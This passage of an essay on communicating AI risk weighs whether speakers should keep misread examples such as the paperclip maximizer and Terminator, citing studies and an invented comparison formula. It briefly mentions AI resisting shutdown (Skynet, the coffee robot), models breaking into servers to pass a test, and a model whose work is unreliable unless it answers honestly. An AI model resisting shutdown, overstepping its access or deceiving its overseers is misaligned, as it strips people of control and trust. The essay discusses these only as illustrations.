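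The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. People with little previous knowledge changed their estimates the most, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs. The survey also had no question about what the argument was, so people may have raised their estimates for reasons Soares didn't give.

Barnett and colleagues treated the Sable scenario as an illustration and a poor substitute for evidence. They mentioned it only to show how much of the book is fiction and didn't dispute any event in it, so the label seems to have worked for them. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, was more sympathetic to its argument but thought the scenario sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. He had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario meant as a forecast, and may have been judging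 Sable partly by that standard. A story labelled as one possibility among many can still lose readers who find that possibility hard to believe.

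## When is a distorted example worth keeping?

A speaker who keeps a famous but misread story can build on what the audience already knows, and one who replaces it with an abstract argument can't. Whether the story is worth keeping depends on how much harm the misreading does and whether the speaker can use the story honestly.

### The case for keeping it

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends *The Terminator*, a story that people worried about AI often disown. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on a podcast and asked whether the danger was real. His guest, Kelsey Piper, answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that science fiction had damaged work on the problem. skluug would have answered yes, apart from the time travel. The film and the serious argument share two premises, that people may build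 AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Listeners who know the film already have both ideas, and skluug thinks that dismissing it makes them feel stupid for no good reason.

As skluug points out, the AI Skynet in *Terminator 2* fights back because its operators "try to pull the plug", which is close to the motive of Russell's coffee robot. People who reject the comparison often say that the film's machines hate humanity, but they may have misread the film. A speaker could therefore keep the example and correct them by quoting the film.

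Disowning a story can also cause new mistakes. skluug cites a Vox article by Dylan Matthews with the headline claim that an AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. Matthews described a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AIs seek influence, and took this to mean they would be good at persuading people. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake. He had meant influence to include control of the military, which makes his scenario closer to the film than Matthews's reading of it.

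The popular version of an example may also teach a smaller lesson that is true. The forum author who kept the paperclips as an "intuition pump" in an introduction for beginners reports in *Outreach success* that some colleagues decided to work on alignment after reading it. The evidence is the author's own account and the introduction is long, so it doesn't show how much the paperclips contributed.

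Physics teachers face a similar choice with the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus at fixed distances. Schrödinger's model replaced these orbits with clouds of probability in 1926, but schools still teach Bohr's. Some education researchers want to drop it because they think it stops students from learning the better model. In *Why we should teach the Bohr model*, McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007) taught both models to engineering students and asked them in the final exam to describe a hydrogen atom. Most students in the first two semesters used Schrödinger's model, but 23% in the first and 29% in the second used only Bohr's. The researchers concluded that a course can include the Bohr model successfully if students compare it with the other models.

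The researchers never tested a course without the Bohr model, because they couldn't persuade any faculty to teach one. Even in such a course, students would already know the model from school and popular culture. Similarly, a speaker can stop mentioning paperclips, but most of the audience will have heard about them from someone else. The physics result is a good reason to contrast a familiar example with a better one, if the speaker has time. It gives much less support for repeating the familiar example without that contrast.

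Even the founders of a field can fail to replace a vivid term with an accurate one. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reports that in 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". It quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks there would be many fewer myths about the subject if their name had been adopted.

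### What keeping it costs

A newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum described looking up AI risk and finding the paperclip maximizer, then the idea of an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. The newcomer's reaction was "this is stupid, and I'm not even going to bother thinking about it". An essay that argued only from computers' speed, memory and planning skill later changed the newcomer's mind. There is no sign that the newcomer had misunderstood the paperclip example, but a reader who thinks it requires a foolish owner has one more reason to dismiss AI risk.

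A weak example can do more harm than no example. Samuel Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested an explanation for this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, using a game about sticks. Participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant who could see all five showed the participant one of them. The contestant would win a reward if the participant chose "longer" or, in other versions, "shorter".

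A six-inch stick is slight evidence for "longer" if the contestant picked it at random, but a contestant who wants "longer" to win will show the longest stick. If the longest of the five sticks is six inches and the other four could equally well be any length from one to six, the average is probably about four. Of the 723 participants, 67% had said beforehand that a contestant would show the strongest evidence first. When the evidence was weak, this group's average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had moved them away from the contestant's side. The other participants averaged 50.1.

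A listener who expects people worried about AI to begin with their best argument may likewise take a silly story as a sign that they have nothing better. Speakers can discourage this by saying that the story is only an introduction and that the evidence comes later. However, the experiment used sticks, which are simpler than arguments, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the paperclip story.

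Even people the story convinces may prepare for the wrong failure. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that most people still imagine a company whose AI naively maximizes paperclips. This makes the hard part look like writing a goal that captures human values. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to reliably do what its operator asks, even if that is making paperclips, once its work is too complicated for people to check.

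Aschenbrenner imagines a future model that proposes a long series of actions and code for running a business. The owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws but can't tell from reading it, and asking the model helps only if it answers honestly. Writing the goal more carefully wouldn't solve this. He gives no evidence of what most people imagine, and his account of the hard part is open to dispute. But an engineer who had learned only the popular lesson would probably work on the instructions and neglect checking the model's work.

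Listeners may also discover that the speaker knew the example was distorted. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial of vaccine messages, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Some people read a COVID-19 vaccine announcement that expressed certainty, and others read one that acknowledged uncertainties. Everyone then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the communicator and intention to get vaccinated both fell further among those who had read the certain version.

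The researchers found no clear evidence that admitting uncertainty had put people off before the conflicting news arrived. Most earlier studies had found that admitting it does some damage. The researchers suggest that people expected uncertainty during a pandemic. Listeners probably expect it about the future of AI too.

Distrust can spread from one claim to a whole subject. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of this group felt key information was missing. These people were explaining their own attitudes, so they may have exaggerated the effect of this communication.

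### Schneider's remark

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the speaker's dilemma in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said scientists had to include all their doubts and caveats. But they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they needed public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

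Critics usually left out that last sentence, which made a complaint about the media look like advice to exaggerate. Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, reports that versions of the remark appeared in hundreds of publications, from *The Economist* to a taxidermy website. In the March 1996 issue of *APS News*, the American Physical Society's newsletter, the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying that "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said.

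Simon told the editor about the false words after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that the version Simon now called correct was still out of context, and that he had explained the context to Simon during a television debate months earlier. Twenty years after the interview, ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009) was still defending him by printing the whole passage.

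His reply also gives two ways out of the bind. Scientists can use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and they can write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that people who want the caveats can find them. He had already recommended such metaphors in a 1990 book, before he answered Simon. But a longer source did little to protect his own remark. People still repeated the short version, even though the full text had appeared in a national magazine.

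The full remark can be criticized too. In it, Schneider hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective, but he didn't say which should come first when they can't be both.

### Simplifying, tolerating an error and asserting one

Whether a misread example is worth keeping depends partly on what the speaker does with the error. Simplifying means leaving out details that wouldn't change what listeners learn. For example, "OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers while trying to pass a test" leaves out the scorer and the message board. Someone who later reads the full investigation will learn more but won't have to correct what they already believed.

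Keeping an example that is known to be misread means saying something true that many listeners are expected to misunderstand. Suppose a lecturer mentions an AI that turns the world into paperclips, knowing that most of the audience will imagine a factory owner told it to make them. If her subject is instrumental convergence, their mistake hardly matters, because the AI would seek resources wherever its goal came from. But if she is explaining how training can produce goals that nobody chose, the audience will miss her main point, which she could have prevented with one more sentence.

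Asserting an error means saying something the speaker knows is false. Someone who has read Colonel Hamilton's retraction and still says that an Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation is lying, even if it is for a good cause. Tolerating an error can easily turn into asserting it, as when a student asks whether the tank story really happened and the teacher says "more or less".

### Examples that keep two meanings

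Some speakers benefit from the errors they tolerate. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe how this happens with technical terms in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings. It becomes strategic when a speaker gains something by keeping two of them available, which may be harmless, as in a pun. In a more manipulative form, which they call "glosslighting" (from "glossary" and "gaslight"), a speaker uses a term that suggests something familiar and impressive, then retreats to a narrow technical definition when someone objects.

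One case is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", which popularized a way of getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The title states that the technique elicits reasoning, but the paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'".

LaCroix and colleagues write about terms, but people can use examples in the same way. A speaker might tell the public about an owner who orders an AI to make paperclips, because the story is alarming and easy to follow. When an engineer objects that no company would give such an order, the speaker replies that the story is really about goals that arise by accident in training. The speaker has used the popular version to get attention and the other version to avoid criticism. Yudkowsky isn't a good example of this, since he has publicly rejected the popular version. Anyone who tells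 the popular version should answer the engineer's objection to that version.

According to LaCroix and colleagues, researchers who can foresee that the public will misunderstand a term, and who could choose another, share responsibility for the result even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. Scare quotes and footnotes don't remove that responsibility. This standard is demanding, and by analogy it would count against anyone who relies on a note to excuse a misleading example.

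The standard seems right when the speaker could easily give a clearer version. It is harder to apply when every alternative misleads somebody, as "squiggle" did. The paper is also a philosophical argument with no measurements of its own, and the experiments by Hou and colleagues suggest that humanlike wording in a single article has little effect on most public opinions about AI. The paper's claim that both utopian and catastrophic stories about superintelligence serve to generate hype for profit fits some companies' marketing, but it doesn't explain well why Yudkowsky and Soares tell people that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

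### A formula for comparing the options

Honesty rules out asserting an error, but it usually leaves a speaker with several options. One rough way to compare them is to count how many people end up with the right lesson and how many with the wrong one:

value = correct readings − c × wrong readings

Here c is the harm of one wrong reading divided by the benefit of one correct reading. If c is 1, one wrong reading cancels one correct reading, and if c is 0.1, ten wrong readings do. People who remember nothing count as zero.

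The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people hear the paperclip story and 600 remember it, 180 correctly and 420 wrongly. Another 1,000 hear a plain argument and 200 remember it, 160 correctly and 40 wrongly. Fewer remember the argument because people tend to forget information sooner when it isn't in a story. If each correct memory counts as 1 and each wrong one as −c, the story is worth 180 − 420c and the argument 160 − 40c.

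The story therefore produces 20 more correct readings than the argument and 380 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if 380c is less than 20, or c is below about 0.05, which means the benefit of one correct reading must outweigh the harm of 19 wrong ones. The story is still better than silence if c is below about 0.43, which may matter to someone who has half a minute in an interview and no time for the argument.

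Now suppose that a correcting note reaches a tenth of the people who remember the story and corrects half of the misreadings among them. It reaches 42 of the 420 people who misread the story and corrects 21 of them, leaving 201 correct readings and 399 wrong ones. The story is now better than the argument if c is below about 0.11. The note corrects few readings, but it doubles the threshold because the story's original lead in correct readings was so small.

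A speaker could instead build the correction into the story, as in the version where Mary wants paperclips because of a quirk in her training. This correction would reach everyone who remembers the story, ten times as many people as the note reaches. If it also corrects half of the wrong readings among them, there will be 390 correct readings and 210 wrong ones, and the story will do better than the argument whenever c is below about 1.35.

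| Option (invented numbers) | Correct | Wrong | Value if c = −0.2 | Value if c = 0.1 | Value if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 180 | 420 | 264 | 138 | −240 |
| Story with a note | 201 | 399 | 281 | 161 | −198 |
| Story with the correction built in | 390 | 210 | 432 | 369 | 180 |
| Plain argument | 160 | 40 | 168 | 156 | 120 |

Small changes to these numbers can reverse the result. If only 150 of the 600 people understood the uncorrected story, the argument would produce more correct readings and fewer wrong ones, so it would be the better choice for any c of zero or more.

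The calculation also assumes that the audience has never heard the story. If everyone already knows the popular version, leaving it out doesn't prevent any misreadings, and mentioning it gives the speaker a chance to correct them. The physics students were in this position with the Bohr model. The case for keeping an example is therefore strongest when the audience already knows it, provided the speaker includes the correction.

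### When the answer changes

The value of c is negative when a wrong reading leaves people better off than learning nothing. Someone who thinks the paperclip story is about careless orders has at least learned to give orders carefully. If that is worth a fifth as much as the intended lesson, c is −0.2, and the uncorrected story does much better than the argument.

People may assume a negative c to defend a story they like. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 380 of the 420 people who misread the story benefit slightly (c = −0.1), while the other 40 dismiss AI risk altogether (c = 2). The average is then 0.1, and if it is the same for people who misread the argument, the argument does better than the uncorrected story.

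Experts usually need a story less than other audiences do, because they can follow and remember an argument. Suppose 90 out of 100 specialists remember whichever version they hear, but 80 understand the story correctly and 85 understand the argument correctly. The argument is then the better choice for any c of zero or more. A specialist's mistake may also do more harm than a layperson's, because specialists decide what to research and build.

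Two alignment researchers who both know the original thought experiment can safely use "paperclip maximizer" as shorthand. LaCroix and colleagues accept that metaphors can be useful among experts who share a background. AI experts don't necessarily have that background, since most of those in Field's survey had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence".

Errors of fact are different because a speaker can usually correct them and keep the story. "Imagine a drone that attacks its operator" teaches the same reasoning as "the Air Force tested a drone that attacked its operator". The TaskRabbit story needs only a phrase such as "with help from researchers". Even if the formula favoured the false version, a speaker who used that version would be asserting something false. The formula also counts only how people read one example, but a listener who notices a false statement has reason to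 doubt the rest of the talk.

The true version may persuade fewer people, but anyone who was convinced only by the simulation was relying on evidence that never existed.
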